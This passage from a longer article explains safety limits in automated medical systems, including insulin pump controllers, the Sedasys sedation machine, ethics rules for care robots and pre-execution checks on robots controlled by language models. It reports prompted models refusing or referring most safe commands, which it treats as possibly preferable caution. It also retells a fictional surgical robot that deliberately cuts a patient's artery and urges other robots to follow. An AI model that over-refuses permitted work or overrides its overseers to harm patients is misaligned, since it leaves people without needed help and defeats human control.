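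A second reviewer would catch more errors but also reject more correct proposals. If two surgeons each caught 39.4% of errors independently and either could reject a proposal, they would catch 63% of errors. They would also reject 41% of correct proposals, compared with 23% for one surgeon. In practice they would probably catch fewer errors, because both would see the same misleading screen.

Breast screening has long used two readers. Sánchez reports that in a large Swedish trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A second person is therefore not always the best use of staff, but the trial did not test having a second person check a robot's plan. The nearest equivalent in surgery is Ryan and colleagues' advice that the team repeat aloud which arm must stay, so that the surgeon can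 correct a misheard order before anyone acts on it.

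## Machines that hold back a drug dose

Closed-loop drug machines measure the patient and adjust the dose without anyone authorising each change. An insulin system that does this every five minutes sets the dose 288 times a day, often while the patient is asleep and no clinician is watching, so its inhibitors have to work without supervision.

### From a glucose reading to a dose

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into cells. An insulin pump gives them a small continuous "basal" dose through a tube under the skin, plus larger doses called boluses for meals or high glucose. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). Glucose below 70 is called hypoglycaemia, which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death if severe.

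An automated system repeats four steps:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes.
2. Software predicts where glucose is heading, either by extending the recent trend or by using a model of how the body absorbs insulin.
3. A controller calculates a dose.
4. Safety checks reduce or suspend that dose if it looks too high, and the pump delivers what is left.

*An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* includes a simple controller for the third step. Leaving out boluses, its formula is:

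insulin rate = *k* × (*e* + 90 × d*G*/d*t*) + basal rate

Here *e* is how far glucose is above its target, d*G*/d*t* is how fast it is rising in mg/dl per minute, and *k* depends on how much insulin the patient uses in a day. For someone who uses 40 units a day, *k* is about 0.018. Suppose this person has a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour and glucose 50 mg/dl above target. If glucose is rising by 1 mg/dl per minute, the controller calculates a rate of about 3.3 units an hour. If glucose is falling at the same speed, it calculates a rate of only 0.1 units an hour.

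Many newer systems use model-predictive control, which simulates how possible doses would affect future glucose and picks the best one. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of glucose monitoring and control, explains that this helps make up for the delays in sensing glucose and absorbing insulin.

Most systems on the market are "hybrid", meaning they adjust the basal rate themselves but rely on the user to request a bolus for each meal. According to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, the first was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, released in 2016.

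### Suspending insulin

The simplest check stops the pump. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes Medtronic's earlier Paradigm Veo, which suspended insulin for up to two hours if glucose was low and the patient didn't respond to an alarm. Stopping when the patient doesn't respond makes sense because a patient with very low glucose may be unconscious.

But a pump that stops insulin only when glucose is already low acts late. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps to automatically tune the basal* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) cites a study in which insulin in the blood peaked an hour after a bolus. Later pumps therefore act on predicted glucose levels. Tandem's Basal-IQ software suspends insulin if it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 mg/dl within 30 minutes, and resumes delivery when the trend reverses. It can suspend insulin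 for at most two hours in any two-and-a-half-hour period, according to *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes*, a case report on one user.

Looking further ahead gives the pump more time to prevent a low, but it also causes more false alarms. Bruce Buckingham's research group tested two versions of a suspension system on patients at home overnight. Vettoretti and Facchinetti report these results:

| | First version | Revised version |
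| --- | --- | --- |
| How far ahead it predicted | 70 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Nights with low glucose, without and with the system | 26% and 19% | 30% and 16% |
| Average morning glucose, without and with the system | 125 and 158 mg/dl | 133 and 144 mg/dl |

The revised version prevented a larger share of the lows and raised morning glucose less. The shorter prediction may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers made other changes too. The revised system restarted insulin as soon as glucose began to rise and did not suspend it if glucose was above 230 mg/dl. It also ignored sudden drops of 40 mg/dl or more between readings, which can happen when a sleeping patient lies on the sensor.

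The higher morning glucose matters because too little insulin is also harmful. It can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids called ketones in the blood, and years of high glucose can damage the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves. Insulin can therefore be safely withheld only for a limited time, which is a good reason to cap suspensions at two hours. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* found only mild rebounds in glucose and minimal ketones after temporary suspensions.

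### A scale for the risk of high and low glucose

An insulin controller would be dangerous if it treated equal deviations above and below the glucose target as equally bad. Patek, Breton and colleagues point out in *Model-Based Control of Type 1 Diabetes in “Risk Space”* that a fall of 40 mg/dl from 110 mg/dl brings a significant risk of hypoglycaemia, while a rise of 40 mg/dl is no major concern.

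Boris Kovatchev, an engineer at the University of Virginia, and colleagues devised a function that puts both directions on one scale of risk. *Diabetes Technology* gives it in two steps, where *G* is glucose in mg/dl:

*f*(*G*) = 1.509 × [(ln *G*)<sup>1.084</sup> − 5.381]

*r*(*G*) = 10 × *f*(*G*)²

The first step stretches the low end of the glucose scale and compresses the high end. The second converts the result into a risk that is zero at 112.5 mg/dl and reaches about 100 at 20 and 600 mg/dl. The risk is about 7.8 at 70 mg/dl and about 7.7 at 180 mg/dl, so a level 42.5 mg/dl below the zero-risk point carries about the same risk as one 67.5 mg/dl above it. At 50 mg/dl, the risk is 22.5.

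For glucose in millimoles per litre, the unit that many countries use, the multiplier becomes 1.794, the exponent 1.026 and the number subtracted 1.861. Software that changed the unit but not these constants would badly miscalculate the risk.

### The brakes method

Hughes and colleagues, also at Virginia, used this idea in 2010 to reduce insulin gradually instead of switching it off. Their "Brakes" method multiplies the basal rate by:

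1 / (1 + *k* × *R*)

*R* is the risk of low glucose, and *k* sets how strongly the pump cuts insulin for a particular patient. According to Vettoretti and Facchinetti, Brakes averages the last 15 minutes of sensor readings, starts cutting insulin when the average is below 120 mg/dl and falling, and stops when the average begins to rise. A second version, "Power Brakes", uses the glucose level predicted 15 minutes ahead, so it can cut insulin sooner.

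Starting at 120 mg/dl requires different constants, because the original function has zero risk at 112.5 mg/dl. *CGM-based prevention of hypoglycemia via hypoglycemia risk assessment and smooth reduction* (Kovatchev, Breton and Patek, 2017), a patent on the method, lists constants for several starting points. For 120 mg/dl, the multiplier is 0.918642, the exponent is 1.29286 and the number subtracted is 7.57332. The table shows how much of the normal basal rate the pump would deliver with *k* = 1 and falling glucose.

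| Glucose | *R*, starting at 120 | Basal rate delivered, starting at 120 | Basal rate delivered, starting at 112.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 mg/dl | 0.27 | 79% | 98% |
| 90 mg/dl | 2.9 | 26% | 37% |
| 70 mg/dl | 9.9 | 9% | 11% |

With the higher starting point, the pump has cut basal insulin by about three quarters by the time glucose falls to 90 mg/dl, well before the patient is hypoglycaemic.

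The patent also gives a formula for *k*:

*k* = exp(−0.7672 − 0.0091 × daily insulin + 0.0449 × correction factor)

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. A patient who uses 40 units a day and has a correction factor of 45 mg/dl has a *k* of about 2.4. At a glucose of 90 mg/dl, this patient would receive 13% of the normal rate. A less sensitive patient, who uses 80 units a day and has a correction factor of 22 mg/dl, has a *k* of about 0.6 and would receive 37%.

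Kovatchev and colleagues tested Brakes on 100 simulated patients whose basal rate was twice what they needed, as might happen after exercise. Without Brakes, 88% fell below 70 mg/dl and 46% fell below 60. With Brakes, 39% fell below 70 and 15% fell below 60.

There are two arguments for reducing insulin gradually, as Brakes does, rather than stopping and restarting it. First, an on-off system has to decide when to stop and restart, so a small sensor error can reverse its decision, whereas with Brakes the error only changes the size of the cut. Second, an on-off system can make glucose oscillate. If the basal rate is too high, glucose recovers while the pump is suspended, then falls again when the pump restarts at the same rate.

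These arguments are convincing, but the evidence for suspension was better. In Vettoretti and Facchinetti's 2019 review, the academic groups had tested all their gradual methods only in simulation, while most suspension methods had been tried on people.

Neither approach can remove insulin that is already in the body, so Kovatchev and colleagues add a traffic-light warning. Green means no risk, yellow means the pump is reducing insulin, and red means that reducing insulin won't be enough and the patient needs to eat some carbohydrate. They suggest showing red at about 65 mg/dl to give the patient time to do so.

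### Insulin that is still active

Because insulin works slowly, a controller can give a second dose before the first has taken effect, which is called insulin stacking. If a patient has a glucose level of 250 mg/dl, a target of 110 and a correction factor of 50, the right correction is 2.8 units. If glucose is still 240 an hour later, a controller that ignores the first dose will give another 2.6 units. Together the two doses could lower glucose by 270 mg/dl, which is more than the patient's starting level.

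Systems prevent stacking by estimating "insulin on board", the insulin still active in the body, and subtracting it from the next dose. If 2 of the first 2.8 units were still active in this example, the controller would give only 0.6 units.

The patent by Kovatchev and colleagues uses the same estimate to make the brakes act earlier. Their formula simplifies to:

corrected glucose = measured glucose − *a* × correction factor × active correction insulin

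The designer sets *a* between 0 and 1. With a glucose level of 150 mg/dl, a correction factor of 50 and one unit of active insulin, *a* = 1 gives a corrected level of 100. The brakes would then cut the basal rate to 46%, although the sensor reading alone would not have triggered them. With *a* = 0.5, the corrected level is 125 and the brakes would not cut the rate.

Other systems set a ceiling on active insulin, which a model has to estimate from past doses because a glucose sensor can't measure it. In the *deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator* paper, a safety layer changes the controller's glucose target when the estimate gets close to the ceiling, which makes the controller suspend insulin. This is close to a hard limit, but the software enforces it using an estimate.

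A fixed ceiling on insulin won't suit a patient all the time. A ceiling low enough for a sleeping patient could hold back insulin the patient needs after dinner. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, explain that a patient's response to insulin changes constantly, so the limit has to adapt. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, use different rules for fasting and for the period after a meal.

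### Time in range and severe lows

Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dl. In the main study of the 670G, which lasted three months, time in range rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*. Newer systems seem to do better. *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients*, an exploratory study from November 2026, reports 79% of time in range and 1.8% below range after 24 weeks. Neither study had a control group, and their participants differed, so the difference in results may not be due to the technology.

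Controlled trials also show a benefit. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) compared 22 surgical patients who used a closed-loop system with 23 who did not. During the day, the closed-loop group spent 73% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 55% for the other group. Both groups spent almost no time below that range at night. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, a meta-analysis from March 2026, found a gain in time in range of about 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day, in people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond poorly to it.

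Severe lows are too rare for most of these studies to measure. None of the 124 people in the 670G study had one over three months, but that adds up to only 31 years of use. The true rate could still be nearly one severe low every ten years.

Fully closed-loop systems don't need the user to announce meals. This removes a task that people forget, but the system can't respond to food until glucose starts to rise, and the insulin then takes time to work. Three trials show how much this matters:

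- *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial at a residential camp, where 16 adolescents used a modified open-source system for three days in each of three modes. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% whether they entered carbohydrates, only announced meals or did neither. With no announcements, they spent no time below 54 mg/dl.
- *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (2025) gave adults one meal without a bolus. Over eight hours, they spent 40% of the time in range with standard insulin and 49% with a faster type, a difference that could be due to chance.
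- *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* tested 26 people with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. They spent 53% of the time in a narrower range, about 101 to 180 mg/dl, compared with 38% on their usual treatment.

The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because the camp figures include nights, when nobody eats. The camp trial was also too small to detect modest differences between the modes. In the dialysis trial, one person had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the closed-loop period, but the system was off at the time. Patients can still come to harm when an automated system is off, so designers need to know how often that happens.

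### Users who turned automation off

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of people with a first-generation system stopped using the automation within three to six months. In some groups, particularly younger ones, average use fell to 50% of the time by six months. In one diverse group of adults, 31% never turned the automation on.

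Their reasons included supply and insurance problems, trouble wearing the devices, frustration with the technology, disappointing results and more work than they had expected. The 670G's safety checks probably added to that work. To use its automatic mode, patients had to prick a finger and calibrate the sensor every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*. They also had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

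Each calibration request makes sense by itself, because a controller shouldn't dose from a sensor that may be inaccurate. But a patient who gets tired of the requests and turns the automation off also loses its protection. People with higher average glucose before they started using the system tended to use the automatic mode less, although they had the most to gain from it.

Medtronic's next design, the 780G, gives correction boluses automatically and lets users adjust the glucose target. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* adds that it has fewer alarms and is simpler to operate. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a direct comparison with the 670G in adolescents and young adults, in which the newer algorithm produced fewer alerts and more time in range, with a similar amount of time in hypoglycaemia.

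Users of Loop, an open-source system, also seem more likely to keep using it. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed 558 people for six months. Only 3% were known to have stopped using Loop, though another 11% stopped sending data for unknown reasons. For the typical user who kept sending data, Loop was adjusting insulin at least 83% of the time. But people who set up an open-source system are probably unusually motivated. Participants' most common complaint was lost connections between devices.

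A closed-loop machine, which adjusts treatment using measurements from the patient, therefore needs a safe way to leave automatic mode. The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control recommends that manufacturers design a fallback mode for when the loop can't work properly. For an insulin pump, the obvious fallback is the patient's usual basal rate, with a clear signal that the automation is off. That rate may be wrong after exercise or a large correction dose, so the pump should account for insulin still active from earlier doses when it switches.

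### Sedasys

Sedasys, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon division, had many sensible inhibitors but failed commercially. It gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. Propofol can stop breathing, and its US label restricts its administration to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys was meant to let a doctor and nurse without that training give propofol for light to moderate sedation.

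The clinician chose a dose rate, and the machine worked out a starting dose and delivered it over three minutes. It monitored breathing, blood oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure. It also asked the patient, by sound and vibration, to squeeze a handset. The FDA's summary of the evidence describes its main limits:

- The first maintenance rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute.
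- The clinician had to wait three minutes between rate increases, and the patient's responses to the handset limited their size.
- The machine gave no propofol unless oxygen was available.
- If blood oxygen fell to 92% or breathing slowed, the machine suspended the drug, then restarted it at a lower rate once the problem cleared.
- If the patient stopped breathing or blood oxygen became very low, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it by hand.

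Low blood pressure triggered an alarm but did not reduce the dose. It can be a reflex reaction to the procedure, in which case reducing the propofol may not be the right treatment, so Ethicon left that decision to the doctor.

Clinicians could bypass the checks on the patient's condition by pressing a button for an extra dose. The machine blocked this dose only if less than 90 seconds had passed since the last one. If the patient had low oxygen or had stopped breathing, it warned the clinician but still allowed the dose. In the main trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of colonoscopies with Sedasys, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol. The warning was weak protection, since clinicians override most warnings from infusion pumps.

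That trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual sedation, in which a nurse gave other drugs under a doctor's direction. The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long blood oxygen fell below 90%.

| | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen shortfall in colonoscopy, in percentage points × seconds | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Oxygen shortfall in upper gut examinations | 38.6 | 60.2 |
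| Colonoscopy patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 min | 6.3 min |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

The difference in oxygen was statistically significant only for colonoscopy. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) said that the machine reduced the risks of oversedation. The smaller oxygen shortfall is consistent with this, but more Sedasys patients were too deeply sedated. There were only 17 such cases in total, so this difference could be due to chance.

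The trial also can't show whether the automatic dose cuts helped. The two groups received different drugs, and Sedasys raised the oxygen flow from 2 to as much as 12 litres a minute when blood oxygen fell, while the usual-sedation group was only required to get at least 2 litres a minute. The extra oxygen could explain much of the benefit, especially since about the same number of patients stopped breathing in each group.

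The FDA's advisers voted 8 to 2 for conditional approval of Sedasys in 2009, but the agency rejected it in 2010 after anaesthesiologists' groups raised safety concerns, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. The agency approved the machine in May 2013 with strict conditions. Patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. One trained team member had to manage the sedation and do nothing else, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

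Ethicon could try to have the last condition removed through two further studies. The first, with 866 patients, would test whether staff responded to alarms, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place. In the second, with 7,430 patients, two rescues by an anaesthesia professional would also keep it in place.

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* lists safety, quality of anaesthesia and money as possible reasons such innovations fail. Money seems the most likely reason here. Citeline put the potential US market at 15 million procedures a year, but the approval excluded sicker patients and anyone who needed deep sedation. Hospitals also had less to gain from replacing the anaesthesia professional in the room if they still had to keep one nearby.

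## Written rules of conduct and the clinical cases they miss

The limits on an insulin pump or a sedation machine are mostly numbers, such as a maximum dose rate. A rule of conduct is broader, because it states how a robot should treat people. The simplest and best known, published by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov in 1942, forbids a robot from injuring a human being or doing nothing while one comes to harm.

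A rule that forbids a robot to injure a person, or to let a person come to harm through inaction, can leave a surgical robot with no permitted option. Cutting out a kidney tumour injures the patient, but leaving it to grow lets the patient come to harm. Chemotherapy raises the same problem because it damages healthy cells along with the cancer.

The rule also ignores probability, even though almost every treatment, and almost every decision not to treat, has some chance of doing harm. Asimov's second rule requires a robot to obey people unless this conflicts with the first, so a robot that followed both would overrule any patient whose refusal of a pill could do harm. Doctors generally have to accept a competent adult's refusal.

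Narrowing Asimov's ban on harm to "unnecessary" harm would require someone to judge which harm is necessary. Researchers have tried to write rules that are more specific than Asimov's but cover more than a single numerical limit.

### A reminder robot that weighs duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a robot to remind patients to take their medicine. According to UConn Today, the robot determines how often to remind them and when to notify an overseer, such as a doctor. In Scientific American, the Andersons wrote that programmers would find it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to foresee every choice a robot will have to make. They therefore gave their robot a principle for comparing actions instead of a list of correct actions.

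The principle rests on the duties to avoid harm, benefit the patient and respect the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, work through one of the Andersons' cases, in which a doctor has prescribed a medicine that would make the patient slightly more comfortable, and the patient refuses to take it on time. An action's score is positive if it fulfils a duty and negative if it violates one.

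| | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the doctor | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Difference (don't notify minus notify) | 0 | −2 | +4 |

The Andersons consider "don't notify" the right answer. Their software reaches it by learning from ethicists' verdicts how large a difference in each duty matters, rather than by adding up the scores. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the method.

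For each case, the ethicists choose the better action, and the software subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. In this case, the result is (0, −2, +4), which serves as an example of a right choice, while the reverse, (0, +2, −4), serves as an example of a wrong one. The software then searches for minimum differences that accept every right choice and reject every wrong one. It starts with minimums low enough to accept everything and raises them only as far as necessary. For this case alone, it is enough to require an autonomy difference of at least −3.

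Suppose the ethicists next consider a heart drug that is dangerous to miss. They score notifying at (+2, +1, −2) and not notifying at (−2, −1, +2), and decide that the robot should notify. The right choice is now (+4, +2, −4), which the existing minimum would reject, so the software has to add a second way for an action to qualify. After both cases, it ranks an action above the alternative if either of these is true:

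- The difference for avoiding harm is at least +1.
- The differences for avoiding harm and for autonomy are both at least −3.

Two cases still leave gaps. If missing a dose would do slight harm, which the ethicists score at −1, and the other scores match those in the first case, each action ranks above the other. The software would treat the two actions as equally good until an ethicist supplied another case.

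A few cases can be enough for a narrow problem. In 2006, Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested an earlier program, MedEthEx, on a dilemma with 18 possible combinations of the three duties. From four training cases, it derived a principle that also covered the others. According to Hooker and Kim, the principle was that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause either any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

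A robot with a principle of this kind can justify a decision by citing the cases the principle is based on. But the method requires ethicists to agree, and Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Hooker and Kim also think the Andersons got the medicine case wrong. In their view, an action violates autonomy only if it interferes with something the patient plans to do. The patient may prefer that the doctor not know about the missed dose, but notifying the doctor doesn't interfere with any plan. Notification would violate autonomy if it led to a loss of privileges, unless the patient had agreed to that in advance. They therefore propose a rule that the robot should notify the doctor if the patient has missed the dose and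 has consented to notification. Under their analysis, the robot should notify the doctor in the original case, because doing so brings some benefit and no harm.

The two pairs of researchers accept the same facts but disagree about what "autonomy" means. Hooker and Kim's definition seems too narrow for medicine, where patients can have good reasons to keep a decision private. But a robot can check for recorded consent much more easily than it can judge whether a violation of autonomy should be scored −2.

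Another of their objections is weaker because it assumes the software adds up scores, when it can instead learn a minimum for autonomy that no amount of benefit outweighs. They argue that if overriding one person would bring one point of benefit to each of 10,000 others, the Andersons would have to score the violation at −10,001 to prevent it.

### A robot that intervenes in conversations

*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) sets out rules for a robot that sits with a patient and a caregiver. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may have trouble telling how they feel. The robot should step in when the conversation threatens either person's dignity.

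Shim and Arkin adapted the governor from software for restraining military robots. The military version only had to permit or withhold lethal force, but the care version also has to choose what to say or do. It has six rules:

| Problem | Test | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yelling | The patient's voice is well above its usual level AND stays there for a set time | Calm the patient |
| Foul language | The patient uses foul words AND their number exceeds a limit | Calm the patient |
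| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver AND is not just saying something like "uh-huh" | Calm the patient |
| Withdrawal | The patient's voice is below a set level AND stays there for a set time | Encourage the patient to talk |
| Leaving early | The seat sensor detects nobody AND this lasts for a set time | Ask the patient to come back |
| Danger | The patient OR the caregiver is at risk | Ask both to stop |

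The robot measures the patient's usual voice level in the first few minutes. For the last rule, it compares the situation with a list of dangers drawn partly from the patient's medical history. If several rules apply at once, it follows an order of priority that was set with expert advice and puts safety first. If two rules have equal priority, it picks one at random. It also keeps a short record of its interventions so that it doesn't repeat one that has just failed.

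An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules warned that some responses could seem to blame the patient, and Shim and Arkin revised them. Later, according to the project page *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers showed videos of simulated interventions to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them. Such interviews can show whether older people find a response appropriate, but not whether the robot improves care.

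Five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behaviour. A caregiver who quietly belittles the patient breaks no rule unless someone has listed belittling as a danger. This is a serious omission in a system meant to protect the dignity of both people, although it is easy to find by reading the rules.

### Checking a language model's plan

Newer robots can take instructions in ordinary language, which a large language model turns into a plan. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built a system called SafeGate to check both the instruction and the plan. It has six stages:

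1. A language model lists the hazards of the command, first from the command alone, then from the surroundings and then from what it knows about the person. It looks for physical and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects. It also lists any missing information.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template in a library that people wrote.
3. A fixed set of rules rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. The rules refer the command to a person if a hazard has no template, if critical information is missing or if the language model is unsure about a critical hazard. Otherwise they authorise it.
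4. Software combines the matching templates into a "task safety contract", and a planner writes a plan to fit it.
5. A checker works through the plan step by step before the robot moves. If repeated repairs don't fix a violation, it rejects the command.
6. A monitor checks the contract while the robot carries out the plan.

The contract contains guards, invariants and abort conditions. A guard must be true before a particular action, an invariant must be true throughout, and an abort condition stops the robot as soon as the monitor detects it. For a hypothetical care robot bringing hot soup to a patient in bed, they might be:

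- **Guard:** the patient is awake and sitting up before the robot hands over the bowl.
- **Invariant:** the bowl stays level.
- **Abort condition:** someone steps between the robot and the bed.

The monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions after it. After stopping the robot, it rejects every later action, so the planner can't restart the task. But a bowl that tips halfway through a long movement could spill before the next check, so a medical robot would also need faster monitors for position and force.

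Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written commands that were safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two earlier rule-checking systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose prompts included safety instructions.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
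| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 93% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 52% | 0% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12% | 0% | 72% |
| SELP | 86% | 26% | Not possible |
| RoboGuard | 75% | 39% | Not possible |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, though the true rate at which it authorises them could still be as high as about 3%. The prompted models didn't authorise any either, so SafeGate's advantage was that it let more safe commands through. It did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information. GPT-4o's caution might be preferable for a robot that handles medicines, even though it would interrupt staff more often.

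The researchers also ran 30 hazardous household scenarios in simulation. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten scenarios in which the danger came from missing information, such as what was in a bottle. However, a system that refused every command would also have scored perfectly. Obi and colleagues then tried SafeGate on a physical robot but reported no success rates.

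SafeGate's rules are fixed, but they still depend on the language model's judgement because they can act only on the hazards and unknowns that the model lists in the first stage. If the model fails to list a drug allergy, no rule applies and the system authorises the command.

### Rules in a prompt or in a separate checker

Putting the rules in the language model's prompt is easier than building a separate checker, but Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that rules in a prompt are hard to audit and to adapt to new settings. They instead put the rules in a separate layer, where people can inspect and change them without altering the model.

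The best evidence for separate checks comes from the RoboRisk benchmark, which Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) review in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*. Six leading AI models controlled a robot arm in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, and caused harm in 9% to 77% of them, depending on the model. RoboRisk's developers then added LEASH, a set of separate checks on the task, on each action and on each irreversible operation. With LEASH, four of the six models caused no observed harm on the physical robot. The robot still completed 84.6% of tasks safely, and the checks added less than 2% to the running time.

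The checks probably helped because each one applied the safety policy to a current camera image just before the robot acted. Better rules can't explain the improvement, since the planner used the same policy. Two of the models still caused harm, though, and 13 physical tasks are too few to show that the other four were safe.

The timing of the checks also mattered in Qin and colleagues' experiments. In 1,000 simulated trials, their system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but systems that checked only before execution did equally well. When conditions changed during a task, their system detected 61.3% of the resulting violations, and the systems that checked only beforehand detected none. A surgical robot would need checks during the task even more, because tissue moves after the robot has made its plan.

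A separate checker would probably also cope better as the number of rules grows, because it can test every rule at every step, whereas a model with a long prompt has to apply the right rule at the right moment. None of these experiments varied the number of rules, so they don't test this.

### Conflicts and unforeseen findings

Shim and Arkin's fixed order of priority makes sense for a short therapy session, but "safety first" can be harmful on a ward. A care robot might have one rule to prevent falls and another to keep patients active. Suppose a patient recovering from a hip operation wants to walk to the bathroom. Walking always carries some risk of a fall, so a robot that always puts preventing falls first will advise the patient to stay in bed every time. The patient loses strength and becomes more likely to fall later.

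Choosing at random between rules of equal priority would be worse, because two similar patients could get opposite advice for no reason. Weighing the duties, as the Andersons' software does, is more sensible, but somebody still has to set the weights or supply the verdicts the software learns them from.

A robot can also encounter something that no rule mentions. Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, describe a fictional operation by a level 4 robot called Jasmine. While the surgeon is not supervising, the robot misses a treatable cancer next to the tissue it is operating on. Six months later the patient returns with weight loss, pain and bleeding, and the cancer is much larger. Nobody had told the patient that a robot would take part in her operation.

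Jones and Bramstedt then imagine that the robot recognises the cancer but is uncertain whether to remove it, report it to the surgeon or ignore it. A rule to stay within the approved plan would make the robot leave the cancer alone, while a rule to prevent harm could make it cut tissue without approval. They recommend that a robot tell the surgeon when it is uncertain.

Asking the surgeon is a good default because the designer doesn't have to foresee the particular finding. However, the surgeon has to be available to answer, and asking wouldn't have helped in the original story, where the robot detected nothing. SafeGate also refers hazards without a template to a person, but someone must then write a new template before the task can go ahead. This is reasonable for a household errand but not when a patient is already under anaesthetic, so a surgical version would have to let the surgeon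 take over.

In Jones and Bramstedt's other story, a level 5 robot called Jim is connected to the internet and keeps learning. During a hernia repair, it deliberately cuts the main artery and vein to the patient's leg and encourages other robots to do the same, which could affect more than 50,000 patients.

The robot disregards the rules here, so writing more of them in the same software wouldn't help. Jones and Bramstedt want a surgeon to be present with full power to override the robot. But a fast-moving robot could cut the artery before the surgeon reacted. A forbidden region around these vessels would be better protection, provided the robot's learning software and network connection could not change it.

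Jones and Bramstedt summarise their recommendations as "HOT-Bot", which stands for humane, oversight and transparency. They describe this as an ethical scaffold rather than a set of engineering solutions, so designers still have to devise mechanisms for principles such as oversight.

### Words that need judgement

Rules often depend on a word that the robot can't apply by itself. For example, a robot can't tell from "avoid unnecessary harm" how much healthy kidney to remove around a tumour. In the hydrogel tests, the kidney robot removed more than twice as much tissue as the surgeon, although both got clear margins every time. Whether removing the extra tissue would be unnecessary in a patient depends on how likely the cancer is to return, how accurate the robot is and how well the patient's other kidney works.

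A designer can replace a vague word in a rule with a number, such as a 6 mm margin. This makes the rule easy to check, but the margin may be wrong for a patient with only one kidney.

Learning from cases doesn't remove this problem. The principle learned by the Andersons' program depends on whether a patient's refusal is "fully autonomous". One patient may turn down a pill after thinking carefully about the nausea it causes, while another may refuse the same pill because an infection has left them confused. The principle gives different answers for these patients, but only if a person has already judged whether each refusal is fully autonomous.

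### Consent that doesn't cover what happens

Even if a robot checks for a patient's consent, that consent may not cover what happens during the operation. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, discuss a hypothetical patient, Ms A, who has severe swelling after breast cancer treatment. Her surgeon recommends using an AI-assisted robot to take tissue from the omentum, a fatty layer in the abdomen, for a transplant. She worries about a machine performing parts of the operation.

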